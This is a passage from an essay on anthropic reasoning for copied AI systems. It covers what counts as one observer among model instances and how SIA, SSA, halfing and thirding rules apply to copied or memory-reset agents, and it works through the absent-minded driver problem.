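The disagreement relates to two ways of understanding functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts interact. In what Shiller calls the system-first approach, we start with a physical system and ask whether its parts have the right organisation. In the pattern-first approach, we look for the right pattern of activity, whatever hardware it runs on. One cluster can contain many minds under the pattern-first approach, but may contain one or none under the system-first approach.

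Bostrom's wire example offers some support for many minds. If a user changes what she types, the other conversations on the chip continue as before, so the conversations can carry out different computations. The two halves of the wire could not do this before step 3. But Bostrom's example ends with two separate machines, and someone who takes the system-first approach may think the separation is essential.

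### Candidates for the unit

People rarely have to ask what counts as one person, because each has one body, one stream of experience and one set of memories. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that human notions of self fit AIs badly because AIs lack this one-to-one match between body, experience and memory. One copy of an AI may receive messages from other copies and not remember writing them. It also usually has no sense of where its computation takes place.

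The post lists six ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self: the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a persona, a single conversation, a model with its tools and memory, a succession of related models, and all running instances of one model taken together. None closely resembles a human self. For example, an AI that identifies with one conversation has little chance to learn and grow, and one that identifies with the weights cannot be aware of everything it is doing.

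A hypothetical company shows how much the choice affects the count. It runs model A on nine servers and model B on one. Together, the ten servers handle 1,000 conversations, each 500 tokens long. In 100 of these, model B takes over from model A halfway through. Both models play the same helpful assistant throughout.

| Unit | Number in this example |
|---|---|
| Set of weights | 2 |
| Server running a model | 10 |
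| One model's part in one conversation | 1,100 |
| Whole conversation | 1,000 |
| Forward pass, counting each token once | 500,000 |
| Persona within one model | 2 |
| Persona shared by both models | 1 |

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the arguments for most of these units. They report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A server is not a much better candidate, because one conversation may move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and each server also handles many other conversations.

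A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports an analogy Chalmers uses to show that a virtual instance can be real. An online shopping cart may exist on several machines around the world, but it is still one cart, and the customer can rely on it to keep its contents.

When a conversation passes from one model to another, Chalmers would count one interlocutor. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to virtual entities that are tied to the memory of a conversation and have only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds, because of what is lost in the handover.

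As a model reads or writes each token, it stores information about that token in the KV cache, where later forward passes can look it up. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote any of the new line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over in the middle of the line, it couldn't use Claude's cache. It would have to read the text from the beginning and make its own plan, which might end in a different rhyme.

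The cache is also important to the case against counting each forward pass as an observer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one pass with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. He considers the persisting conversation partner an illusion, and thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are individual passes and physical implementations of a model. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks the cache. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the pass for the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) also oppose Birch and defend the idea that the characters a model plays could be lasting minds.

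Personas have become a more serious candidate for what counts as one observer because researchers can now find traces of them inside models. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which three models each played 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost". In one model, Gemma, four directions in its internal activity accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. Someone might therefore count one mind for each persona in each conversation, or one for each persona in each model, however many conversations it appears in. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects that finding a cause of a trait such as flattery does not show where one AI mind ends and another begins.

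Anthropic reasoning leaves fewer candidates for the observer than this debate suggests. SSA and SIA compare observers by their evidence, and a set of weights or a shared persona has no single body of evidence, since one of its conversations may be about tax and another about poetry. Weights and personas therefore make more sense as reference classes than as observers. Forward passes can serve as observer-moments, so Birch and his critics might agree on how many a conversation contains even if they disagree about whether one mind lasts through all of them.

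Shiller partly avoids the problem when projecting the number of digital minds by estimating how much computation AIs will do. An anthropic rule could also count computation, but it would then need a way to treat work that a server repeats.

### When a server repeats itself

Servers often repeat computations that have already been run. According to Rethink Priorities, a server deletes its stored work, called the cache, after each response, so the model has to process the whole conversation again when the user replies. Beckmann and Butlin say that companies usually rebuild the cache when a conversation moves to another server, because storing and transferring it costs too much. If the original computation produced mental states, rebuilding the cache may produce them again.

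Suppose a conversation is equally likely to contain one exchange or ten, and the server reprocesses the whole conversation so far at each new exchange. The model then processes the first exchange once in a short conversation and ten times in a long one. If every run counts, SIA has the strange result that an instance in its first exchange should be 10/11 sure the conversation will be long, simply because a long conversation would repeat that exchange more often.

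One could avoid this by denying that the repetition is a new observer. Beckmann and Butlin allow two descriptions. Each server may host a new instance that begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history, or there may be a single instance whose internal state is occasionally rebuilt. Under the second description, an anthropic rule based on counting instances would give even odds, but one based on counting moments might still favour the long conversation.

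A single run can also produce two conversations. If two users sent exactly the same question, a server could compute the answer once and send it to both.

### When identical runs receive different inputs

Runs of a language model that start from the same prompt rarely stay identical for long. The model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the runs soon produce different text unless the operator fixes the random choices. Users' replies then differ too. Even recomputing the same text can introduce tiny rounding differences, though Beckmann and Butlin think these are probably too small to change what the model represents.

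Once the runs have different evidence, unification counts them separately too. In the coin example, suppose each instance now reads a random number and its evidence is otherwise unchanged. The table shows the probability of heads under SIA after an instance has read its number.

| Possible numbers | If every run counts | If identical runs count once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1001 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/1001 | 1/3 |
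| 10 | 1/1001 | 1/11 |
| 1,000 | 1/1001 | about 1/633 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1001 | about 1/1000 |

If every run counts, the numbers don't affect the probability of heads, because on average 1,000 times as many instances read any given number on tails as on heads. If identical runs count once, the probability of heads depends on the chance that at least one instance reads the given number. With d possible numbers, this chance is 1/d on heads and 1 − (1 − 1/d)^1000 on tails. For ten numbers, it is 1/10 on heads and almost exactly 1 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/11.

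The last column is a problem for unification. On this view, the instance should give heads a probability of 1/2 before it reads a number from a million possibilities, and about 1/1000 afterwards, whichever number it reads. It can predict this change before looking. A defender could reply that reading the numbers really turns one observer into nearly a thousand, but it is still odd that an instance should become almost certain of tails by reading a number it knows has nothing to do with the coin.

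### Weighting observers by how easily they can be found

Some proposals give each copy a weight instead of choosing whether to count a thousand copies as a thousand observers or as one. They build on the universal prior of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. If you feed random bits into a computer that can run any program, the chance of entering a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the chance. The universal prior gives a sequence of observations the total probability of all the programs that would output it, so sequences that a short program can output get most of the weight.

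In the late 1990s, Wei Dai proposed applying this to observers in a theory called UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Dai has since rejected it. Its supporters usually picture a program with two parts. One part describes a world, and the other describes where to find a particular observer-moment in it. An observer-moment has more weight if both descriptions are short.

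If a short description picks out a group of N identical copies, specifying one of them takes about log2 N more bits, which reduces its weight to about 1/N of a lone copy's. The N copies together therefore have about the same weight as one lone copy. In the coin example, each of the 1,000 instances takes about ten extra bits and gets about a thousandth of the weight, so the probability of heads stays near 1/2.

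Unification gives the same answer in that example, but weighting does better with the thermometers. Each of the million instances gets about a millionth of the weight. Together, the instances that read 20 have 99% of the weight if the building is at 20 degrees and 1% if it is at 25, so a reading of 20 is still good evidence that the building is at 20.

Weighting also works for infinitely many copies. A probability cannot be divided equally among infinitely many observers, but unequal weights can shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. A finite total also limits how strongly the theory favours worlds with huge populations.

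Supporters apply the theory to a computer two atoms thick that splits into two computers, each one atom thick. A program can locate the mind in the thick computer by pointing to either layer, so the thick computer has as much weight as the two thin ones together, and the split leaves the total weight unchanged. Bostrom's argument instead implies that the split doubles the amount of experience. Critics of the weighting approach imagine that someone living in the thick computer must either move to a thin one or toss a coin and have her simulation shut down if it lands tails. If thickness doubles her weight, both options halve her expected weight, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

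A supporter could answer that a program could find the computer once and then follow it instead of pointing to atoms, so losing a layer would hardly matter. The deeper difficulty is that the weights depend on how the shortest program finds the observer. Suppose it gives coordinates in space instead of picking out the group of copies and then one member. The coordinates of a lone copy may take as many bits as those of each of the thousand. If so, tails has 1,000 times the weight of heads, and the probability of heads falls back to 1/1001.

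No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so we can't simply calculate which answer is right. The lengths also depend on which universal computer we choose, and the shortest program might not have separate parts for the world and the location.

Another objection is that identical copies can get very different weights. Suppose you wake once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, and can't tell which room you are in. On one version of the theory, you are three times as likely to be in Room 1, because 1 is shorter than 2 in binary. You should then accept a bet that pays $30 if you are in Room 1 and costs $70 if you are in Room 2, because you expect to gain $5. But you would accept it in both rooms and lose $40 overall. A supporter might reply that the weights measure how much we care about each copy, not how likely we are to be it, but it is hard to see why anyone should care less about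 a copy because its room has a longer number.

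## What an agent should believe after being copied or having its memory erased

An operator saves an agent's state to a file and tosses a fair coin. She runs the agent from the file once if the coin lands heads and nine times if it lands tails. She could copy the agent by starting all nine runs at once on nine servers, or she could do the runs one after another on a single server, reloading the file each time to erase what the agent learned in the previous run. The agent knows the plan, and every run starts with the same memories and receives the same inputs. How confident should the agent be that the coin landed heads? The answers below count each run as one observer unless otherwise noted.

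### Copies and resets

In both versions, one run has the agent's evidence if the coin landed heads, and nine do if it landed tails. The agent can't tell from its memory or inputs whether the other eight are running now or ran last week. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, therefore apply the literature on Sleeping Beauty both to an AI with an erased memory and to one that knows it is one of several copies in the same state. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropic Decision Theory*, also asks one question of both a Beauty who has just woken and one who has just come into existence.

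*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) suggests that we can treat all the instances of a program as one agent with imperfect recall, because each instance lacks information that the others have. The paper also mentions a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious mistake. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules prevent it from storing anything about him, so it can't tell how many mistakes he has made before.

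The two cases can differ in timing. When the runs happen one after another, the operator can wait to toss the coin until the first run has finished, and Elga's argument for 1/3 relies on this. When nine copies start at the same time, the coin has to land first. But the operator could also start one copy, toss the coin and then start the other eight, so the difference comes from the schedule rather than from copying itself.

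Whether the agent had an earlier self may matter more. The usual argument for 1/2 is that Beauty already expected to wake up, so she learns nothing when she does. A copy made from a saved file remembers the same expectation. Schwarz models memory loss as a kind of splitting, in which Beauty's Sunday beliefs have two successors if the coin lands tails, and he says that every account of such splits he knows of leads to 1/2. An agent that a machine creates from scratch has no earlier expectation to preserve. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* argues for distinguishing the version with newly created agents from the original problem.

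Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thinks the earlier self is irrelevant. He imagines a sailor who stays with a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child (heads) or two (tails). If he has only one, the mother will be the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. Suppose you are his child and know all this, but not which city comes first. Your mother had an even chance of having a child on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so you should give heads a probability of 1/3. If you then learn that your city comes first, your birth was certain either way, and the probability of heads goes back to 1/2, as it does for Beauty when she learns it is Monday. Neal regards Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty as two "children" of Sunday's Beauty.

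The analogy is weaker for copies of a program. The sailor's child knows who his mother is, and she might have had no child. But everything a copy knows about itself would also be true of the other copies.

### Three rules and what each one costs

As in the formulas for SSA and SIA, n(w) counts the moments that share the agent's evidence E, and N(w) counts those in its reference class. Here w is a complete history of the world. The three general rules are:

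Generalised thirding: P(w | E) ∝ P(w) × n(w)

Double halfing: P(w | E) ∝ P(w) if n(w) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Single halfing: P(w | E) ∝ P(w) × n(w) / N(w)

Tewolde and colleagues state the first two in terms of games. Under generalised thirding, the probability of being at a particular point is the chance of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to all points that look the same. Under double halfing, the probability of a history is its chance divided by the chance of reaching at least one such point.

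Kovarik and colleagues note that generalised thirding is SIA. Double halfing is SSA with the smallest possible reference class, which contains only moments with exactly the agent's evidence, and single halfing is SSA with a wider class. The names come from the answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, but *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) stresses that they refer to methods of calculation, which give other fractions in other problems.

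The table applies them to a coin toss that results in one copy on heads and N copies on tails. The reference class for single halfing is all the copies.

| What the agent knows | Generalised thirding | Double halfing | Single halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one of the copies | 1/(N + 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It is copy number 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | N/(N + 1) |
| It is some other copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With nine copies on tails, the top row becomes 10%, 50% and 50%, and the second row becomes 50%, 50% and 90%. If the reference class also includes one moment of the original agent before the copying, single halfing instead gives heads 36% at first and 83% once the agent knows it is copy number 1.

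Each rule has odd consequences for the agent's beliefs. Under generalised thirding, the agent gives heads 50% before it is copied, even though it knows it will give heads 10% right afterwards. This breaks the principle that if you are certain what you will reasonably believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. Elga took Sleeping Beauty to be a counterexample to that principle, because the agent knows its position beforehand and has lost track of it afterwards.

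A double halfer has no such problem when it is copied, but it has one when it reads its copy number. Its credence in heads can then stay at 50% or fall to zero, but it can't rise. Normally, if a piece of news would lower your confidence, the opposite news would raise it. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) defends a "hybrid" model in which Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. He argues that the model only appears to violate the usual rule for updating, because learning the day changes her reference class. This answers the objection that the model breaks the rule, but the agent can still foresee that reading its number will never make it more confident of heads.

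Single halfing does worst. Under it, copy number 1 is 90% sure of heads, even if the operator has not yet tossed the coin. The same problem also arises without copying or forgetting. Kovarik and colleagues describe a game that lasts one or two rounds, depending on a fair coin. A player who has a perfect memory and can see that this is the first round should give a second round a probability of 1/2. Single halfing gives it 1/3, because the first round makes up all of a short game but only half of a long one.

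Once a copy is running, generalised thirding works best of the three. The agent has a 20% chance of finding that it is copy number 1, which would raise its credence in heads to 50%, and an 80% chance of finding that it is not, which would lower it to zero. The average is 10%, the same as its credence before it learns its number. The drawback, as always with SIA, is a strong preference for hypotheses with large populations.

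### Conditioning on everything the agent remembers

Neal wants to reach the thirder's answers without a reference class or any special assumption about observers. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you take everything you remember, down to the most trivial detail, and work out how probable it is under each hypothesis that *someone* has exactly those memories. You ignore the fact that you are the one who has them.

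To show why the trivial details matter, he imagines an experiment with one to twenty subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that at least one subject got this sequence, the probability that there are twenty subjects is 6.9%, and the probability that there is one is 0.9%. That can't be right, because the particular sequence you tossed shouldn't be evidence of how many other people are there.

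Now add your hair colour, your school and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that a given subject matches all of this is some minute number ε. With n subjects, the chance that somebody matches is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

which is almost exactly nε when ε is so small. Each total is then probable in proportion to its size, from 0.5% for one subject to 9.5% for twenty, and the coin tosses drop out of the calculation. This is also what SIA implies.

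The same reasoning gives Sleeping Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads. Monday and Tuesday mornings will differ in small details, such as her heart rate, her blood sugar and perhaps whether a fly on the wall crawls up or down. She wakes twice on tails and only once on heads, so her precise experience has two chances to occur on tails and is twice as probable.

Neal checks the answer by adding a Prince who sleeps in the same room, wakes on both days however the coin lands, and also forgets Monday. Neal says that when the Prince finds Beauty awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because on heads she would be awake on only one of the two days. Beauty has the same information, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree. A double halfer could argue that both should answer 1/2, since the Prince was certain to find her awake on at least one day. But then the Prince would learn nothing about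 the coin from seeing her awake, which is hard to accept.

The method gives a different result for identical programs. If every copy is certain to have the same memories, ε is 1 and somebody with those memories exists whichever way the coin lands, so the probability of heads stays at 50%. If each copy then reads some random bits, the probability of heads changes. With nine copies on tails, it falls to 33% after one bit, 15% after three and almost exactly 10% after ten, whatever the bits are. Counting identical runs as a single run leads to the same odd shift.

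Full non-indexical conditioning is the same calculation as double halfing, because both depend only on whether the agent's evidence occurs at least once in a history. Neal gets 1/3 for a human Beauty because he includes the fly in her evidence, and a double halfer who did the same would also get 1/3.

Neal defends his method by saying that identical experiences are arguably impossible in principle. He warns against thought experiments with fantastic assumptions, and for most of his problems he considers only universes too small to contain two observers with the same memories. This is reasonable for humans, but an operator can easily load the same file twice and send both runs the same input. A robot with a camera will pick up ten random bits almost at once, so it will rarely face the choice between 50% and 10%. But for a program that runs on fixed inputs with no source of randomness, as in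 many tests, Neal's method and SIA give different answers.

### The copying lottery

*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes how a conscious program might win the lottery by copying itself. The program buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket loses, the program wakes up. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program and runs them for ten seconds, long enough for each to experience the win. It then compares the copies bit by bit and, if they match, merges them into a single program. The draw depends on a quantum event, so if all quantum outcomes occur in separate branches of reality, every ticket wins in some branch.

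Five seconds after waking, the program has not yet looked at the result. Generalised thirding multiplies the one-in-a-billion chance of a win by the trillion copies that exist if the ticket won, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a win. After fifteen seconds, the copies have merged, so one program exists whether or not the ticket won, and the odds are back to about a billion to one against. What should the program expect before the draw?

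If the trick works, the program can expect to see a win and remain a winner, since it would feel nothing when the copies merged. Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept this because it would give the program "anthropic psychic powers". With some extra computing, it could steer its future experience into a branch it would otherwise almost never reach. Other people would notice nothing unusual, because one ticket in a billion would still win. A commenter added that the program could skip the merger and use its winnings to keep the copies running in step forever.

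When Yudkowsky put the problem to him, Bostrom answered that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Generalised thirding gives these expectations at the two times, but they are inconsistent, because whether the program has won doesn't change between them. If the probability of a win is 99.9% at five seconds, it should also be 99.9% at fifteen.

In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, some readers defended Bostrom by treating the merger as the destruction of all the copies but one. Each winner then has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of continuing, which changes the odds from 1,000 to 1 in favour to a billion to one against. The arithmetic is correct, but each winning copy has to regard the merger as almost certain death, even though the resulting program has all of the copy's memories.

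These answers assume that some future experiences will belong to the program and others will not. One could instead say that there are only experiences at different times, some of which resemble each other. Yudkowsky objects that selfishness would then make no sense, and that a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear because somebody else would hit the ground. He adds that even if he resolved to care only about the versions of himself that win, he would still expect to wake up and see the losing numbers. Several commenters replied that a selfish agent can care about whichever future being has its memories and character, without any deeper fact about which one is "me". This seems a good answer to the objection about selfishness, but it doesn't settle what the program should expect to see next.

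Another option is to deny that a trillion identical copies have more weight than one. Besides the general objections to counting identical runs once, Yudkowsky points out that the program might be able to avoid this result. Each copy could look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before the merger, so for those few seconds there would be a trillion distinct experiences of winning. Double halfing has the same weakness. It keeps the chance of a win at one in a billion while the copies are identical, but if each first sees a random picture from a large enough collection, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1 in favour, then drop back when the copies forget the pictures.

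Yudkowsky's last option comes from quantum mechanics, which gives each branch a measure that determines how likely we are to find ourselves in it. When a branch splits, the parts share its measure, and if they merge, their measures add back up to the original. A program that split into a trillion branches and merged again would therefore have the same total measure throughout. Yudkowsky doesn't know how to write a similar rule for ordinary computers, where an operator can add processors or move them from one mind to another. The weighting schemes based on Solomonoff's prior come close, but only if the shortest program finds the copies as a group.

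*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* sidesteps the question by looking at what the agent would give up. Its agent values the average welfare its copies will have after it has stopped running. It would not give up a chocolate bar now so that one of its copies could have two after a win, because the gain is multiplied by the chance of winning and divided by the number of copies. By this measure, copying does not make a win worth more, but an agent that added up its copies' welfare instead of averaging it would value the win differently.

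### Robots with misleading histories

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replaces the single agent with a population of robots that learn from experience and are sometimes copied. Each robot tries to earn as much reward as it can. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of seeing a flash of light, and each flash turns one robot into ten. Out of 100 robots, about 50 see no flash and the other 50 become 500. A robot picked at random from the resulting 550 has a 91% chance of remembering a flash, although the physical frequency of flashes is 50%.

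The robots could cope with this bias by learning to expect flashes 91% of the time, but in other cases the bias can change over time. In one of Kosoy's examples, retold here with colours, a red robot always turns blue, and a blue robot always becomes two robots, one red and one blue. The population starts with one red robot, so there is one blue robot after the first step, and one red and one blue after the second. Half of the robots are then blue. After the third step, two thirds of the robots remember being blue at step two, because the blue robot has left two successors and the red robot only one. That proportion then changes to 3/5, then 5/8, and eventually settles near 0.618, so no single probability for being blue at step two is right for the whole population at every time.

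The robots' later actions can also change what they seem to have observed. Suppose that pressing a button turns a robot red or blue with equal probability. If all the robots then take an action that duplicates every red robot, two thirds of them will remember turning red, compared with one third if the action duplicates the blue robots instead. The button's apparent odds therefore depend on what the robots choose to do after pressing it. Ordinary learning methods assume that an observation can't depend on later actions, so a robot that uses these methods may never find a stable description of its world.

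Kosoy's solution uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within that set. One can picture this as a game against an opponent, Murphy, who tries to keep the agent's reward low:

1. Murphy chooses a time and guesses how the robots will behave until then.
2. A simulation based on this guess produces a population of robots, and a random draw picks the history of one of them.
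3. The agent receives the observations in that history, in order.
4. If the agent ever acts differently from Murphy's guess, it gets the highest possible reward from then on. It also gets this reward once the chosen time has passed.

The fourth rule gives Murphy a reason to guess correctly, so the agent's observations follow the same pattern as a random robot's memories, whichever time Murphy chooses. Because the guess also covers the robots' later actions, the hypothesis can describe a button whose apparent odds depend on those actions.

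If the robots can learn this hypothesis, the average robot will eventually do nearly as well as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy thinks this is also the best average any policy could achieve, but she says this still needs checking. The argument works for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so it doesn't require deciding how to count minds. She compares different ways of counting to frames of reference in physics.

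This guarantee covers how well the average robot will do, but not what a particular robot in the lottery should expect to see. The basic model also has no memory erasure, although she outlines a larger one that would include it.

### Whether there is a probability to find

Wei Dai, who had been thinking about copying and probability since 1997, spent years looking for rules for what a copied agent should expect to experience. In the same comments, he reports that he gave up and decided that agents that can copy and merge themselves should not use such probabilities to make decisions. He notes that these probabilities are linked to beliefs about one's own position. If a copy is about to see its number, its probability of seeing a 3 should equal its probability of being copy 3, so anyone who rejects probabilities about which copy they are must also reject probabilities about what they will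 see.

He also saw a difficulty in doing without them. Many of our preferences concern what we expect to experience. Someone who faces torture in an hour might wonder whether to make many copies of themselves that will escape it, and that question is hard to understand without some notion of expecting to be one of the copies.

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) gives the most developed case against self-locating probabilities. Adlam separates two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, you are actually uncertain about how long your body slept. Each possible world contains one answer, and biology makes some answers likelier than others. She calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating. Uncertainty is purely self-locating if all the possibilities lie within a single world. In Elga's Dr Evil case, a man learns that a duplicate with exactly his thoughts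 now exists, and he can't tell whether he is the original. No physical process put him in one body instead of the other, so he has no physical chances on which to base a probability.

The boundary between purely self-locating uncertainty and ordinary uncertainty can be narrow. Suppose that a machine makes two copies of someone, and an experimenter dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. If the copies know every physical fact about the set-up, they are uncertain about their own hair only because they don't know which copy they are. But if exactly one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, and the copies don't know which, then the copy with sore eyes can work out its hair color by learning which dye stings, which is an ordinary question about chemistry.

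Adlam argues that rationality does not require an agent to divide its credence within a world in any particular way. In Bostrom's prison, most of the prisoners win if they all bet on blue, but she answers that this only shows what to do if the goal is for as many prisoners as possible to win. She also does not accept equal division as a basic principle of reason, citing Bertrand's paradox, in which equally natural ways of drawing a random line across a circle give different probabilities for the line's length. Copies of a program raise a similar difficulty, since one could divide credence equally between conversations, servers or units of computation.

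She still allows that reason may determine how we should divide credence between whole worlds. She thinks this supports double halfing for Beauty and may undermine some arguments about multiverses and whether we live in a simulation.

A critic can answer that her view rules out too much evidence, because under double halfing the million identical instances with thermometers would again learn nothing from their readings. The problem disappears if each instance knows its serial number, because "Instance 4,207 reads 20 degrees" is ordinary evidence about the building and every rule gives the same result. Without serial numbers, the instances would still seem to have good evidence, but it is hard to explain why if nothing counts against an instance being one of the few with a faulty thermometer.

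Perspective-based reasoning reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. According to *Anthropics and Embedded Agency*, a first-person perspective is like an axiom. You reason from it and can't analyse it further, so there is no class of observers from which "I" was randomly drawn, and probabilities for "today is Monday" or "I am this particular person" have no meaning. The theory also supports double halfing and rejects the doomsday argument. It forbids mixing reasoning from different perspectives, so two people may disagree even after sharing all their information. A supporter could therefore let Beauty and the Prince give different answers, which Neal regards as unacceptable.

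The post compares this with a standard model of AI agents, in which the agent is outside its environment and exchanges inputs and outputs with it. Such an agent doesn't need to represent itself as one object among others. But an agent that can read its operator's logs may find nine entries for itself. If it then looks up its own number, "I am copy 4" is either true or false, so it is odd to say that the question of which copy it is was meaningless just before it looked. Adlam's version avoids this objection because she can accept that the question has a true answer and deny only that reason determines the probability of each answer.

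Some of the disagreement may be about words. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* says that its author and a thirder would accept the same bets and can easily translate each other's statements. It argues that 1/3 correctly describes the average awakening, but that it is a mistake to treat taking part in the experiment as evidence that the coin landed tails. *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, by apeinthecoat102771, dismisses the distinction between self-locating and other evidence as a source of confusion.

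Translation works well for a single question about Beauty's coin, where both sides agree on how many awakenings follow each result, but it can't remove every difference between the rules. For example, a single halfer who knows that she is copy number 1 is 90% sure that a fair coin will land heads when the operator tosses it tomorrow, while a thirder in her position is 50% sure.

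## Choosing a policy for all copies instead of a probability for each

The designer of a program that will run many times can often avoid deciding what each run should believe. Suppose the operator who tosses a fair coin and runs a saved agent once on heads and nine times on tails gives each run a button that earns $4 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. Every run has the same program and the same inputs, so either all of them press or none do. If they all press, the expected result is ½ × 4 − ½ × 9, a loss of $2.50, so the designer should write a program that doesn't press the button. She needs to know the odds of the coin, the number of runs and the payoffs, but not how confident a run should be that the coin landed heads.

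A run that considers only its own press can easily get this wrong. If it gives heads a 50% probability, it expects to gain $1.50, so it presses.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for several actions, for each situation the agent can tell apart. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the best expected result, judged before the problem begins. An agent chooses updatelessly if it follows that policy instead of first working out new probabilities from what it sees. The game theorist John Isbell described an early version of this idea in 1957, when he pictured a forgetful decision maker as an organisation that gives instructions in advance to many agents with the same interests.

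### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

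He can't plan to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, because he can't tell them apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice partly to chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

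4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3. Randomizing helps only because he may face the same decision twice on one trip. An agent who never faces the same decision twice always has a non-random policy at least as good as any random one.

Once he is on the road, he seems to have a reason to abandon the plan. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems worth 2, twice as much as the motel. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

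Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so a thirder assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he now picks a new probability to use from here on, the best choice is 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. The only plan he wouldn't want to change at an intersection is to continue with probability 4/9, but that plan is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

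Piccione and Rubinstein describe another way for the driver to review his plan. He considers changing only his present action and assumes that, if he faces the choice again, he will continue with probability 2/3 as planned.

| Action now | Payoff if at the first intersection (probability 3/5) | Payoff if at the second (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

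Continuing from the first intersection is worth 2 because he then has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending up at the motel. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to deviate. Their expected values are higher than 4/3 because the driver's weights count a trip once for each intersection it reaches, so trips that end at the first exit, which are worth nothing, are counted only once.

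The tie follows from p being optimal. For any p, continuing instead of exiting gains the driver 4 − 3p at the first intersection and loses him 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The total is 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is also the slope of the expected payoff, 4p − 3p². The slope is zero at the best p, so a thirder who considers one action at a time sees no gain from changing his plan. A halfer keeps the original probability of each trip and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip, which gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3 at the best p. He then values exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he abandons the best plan.

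Piccione and Rubinstein were unsure which way of reasoning at the intersection is right, but they thought it obvious that the driver should commit to the best plan if he can. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, also have players commit to a strategy before the game starts, but the players choose one that stays optimal even in situations they don't expect to reach.

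### Pairing beliefs with a decision theory

The driver's conclusion depends on whether he treats his choice at the other intersection as fixed, and decision theorists disagree about whether he should. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would cause, so it takes its copies' choices as given. An agent following evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action, and its own choice is strong evidence of what its copies choose.

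*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* illustrates the difference with a game in which two people can each open a box. Whatever the other person does, you do better by opening yours. But if you both open them, you can each expect to lose $10, and if neither of you does, you lose nothing. If the other person is your clone, an evidential theorist leaves the box shut and a causal theorist opens it.

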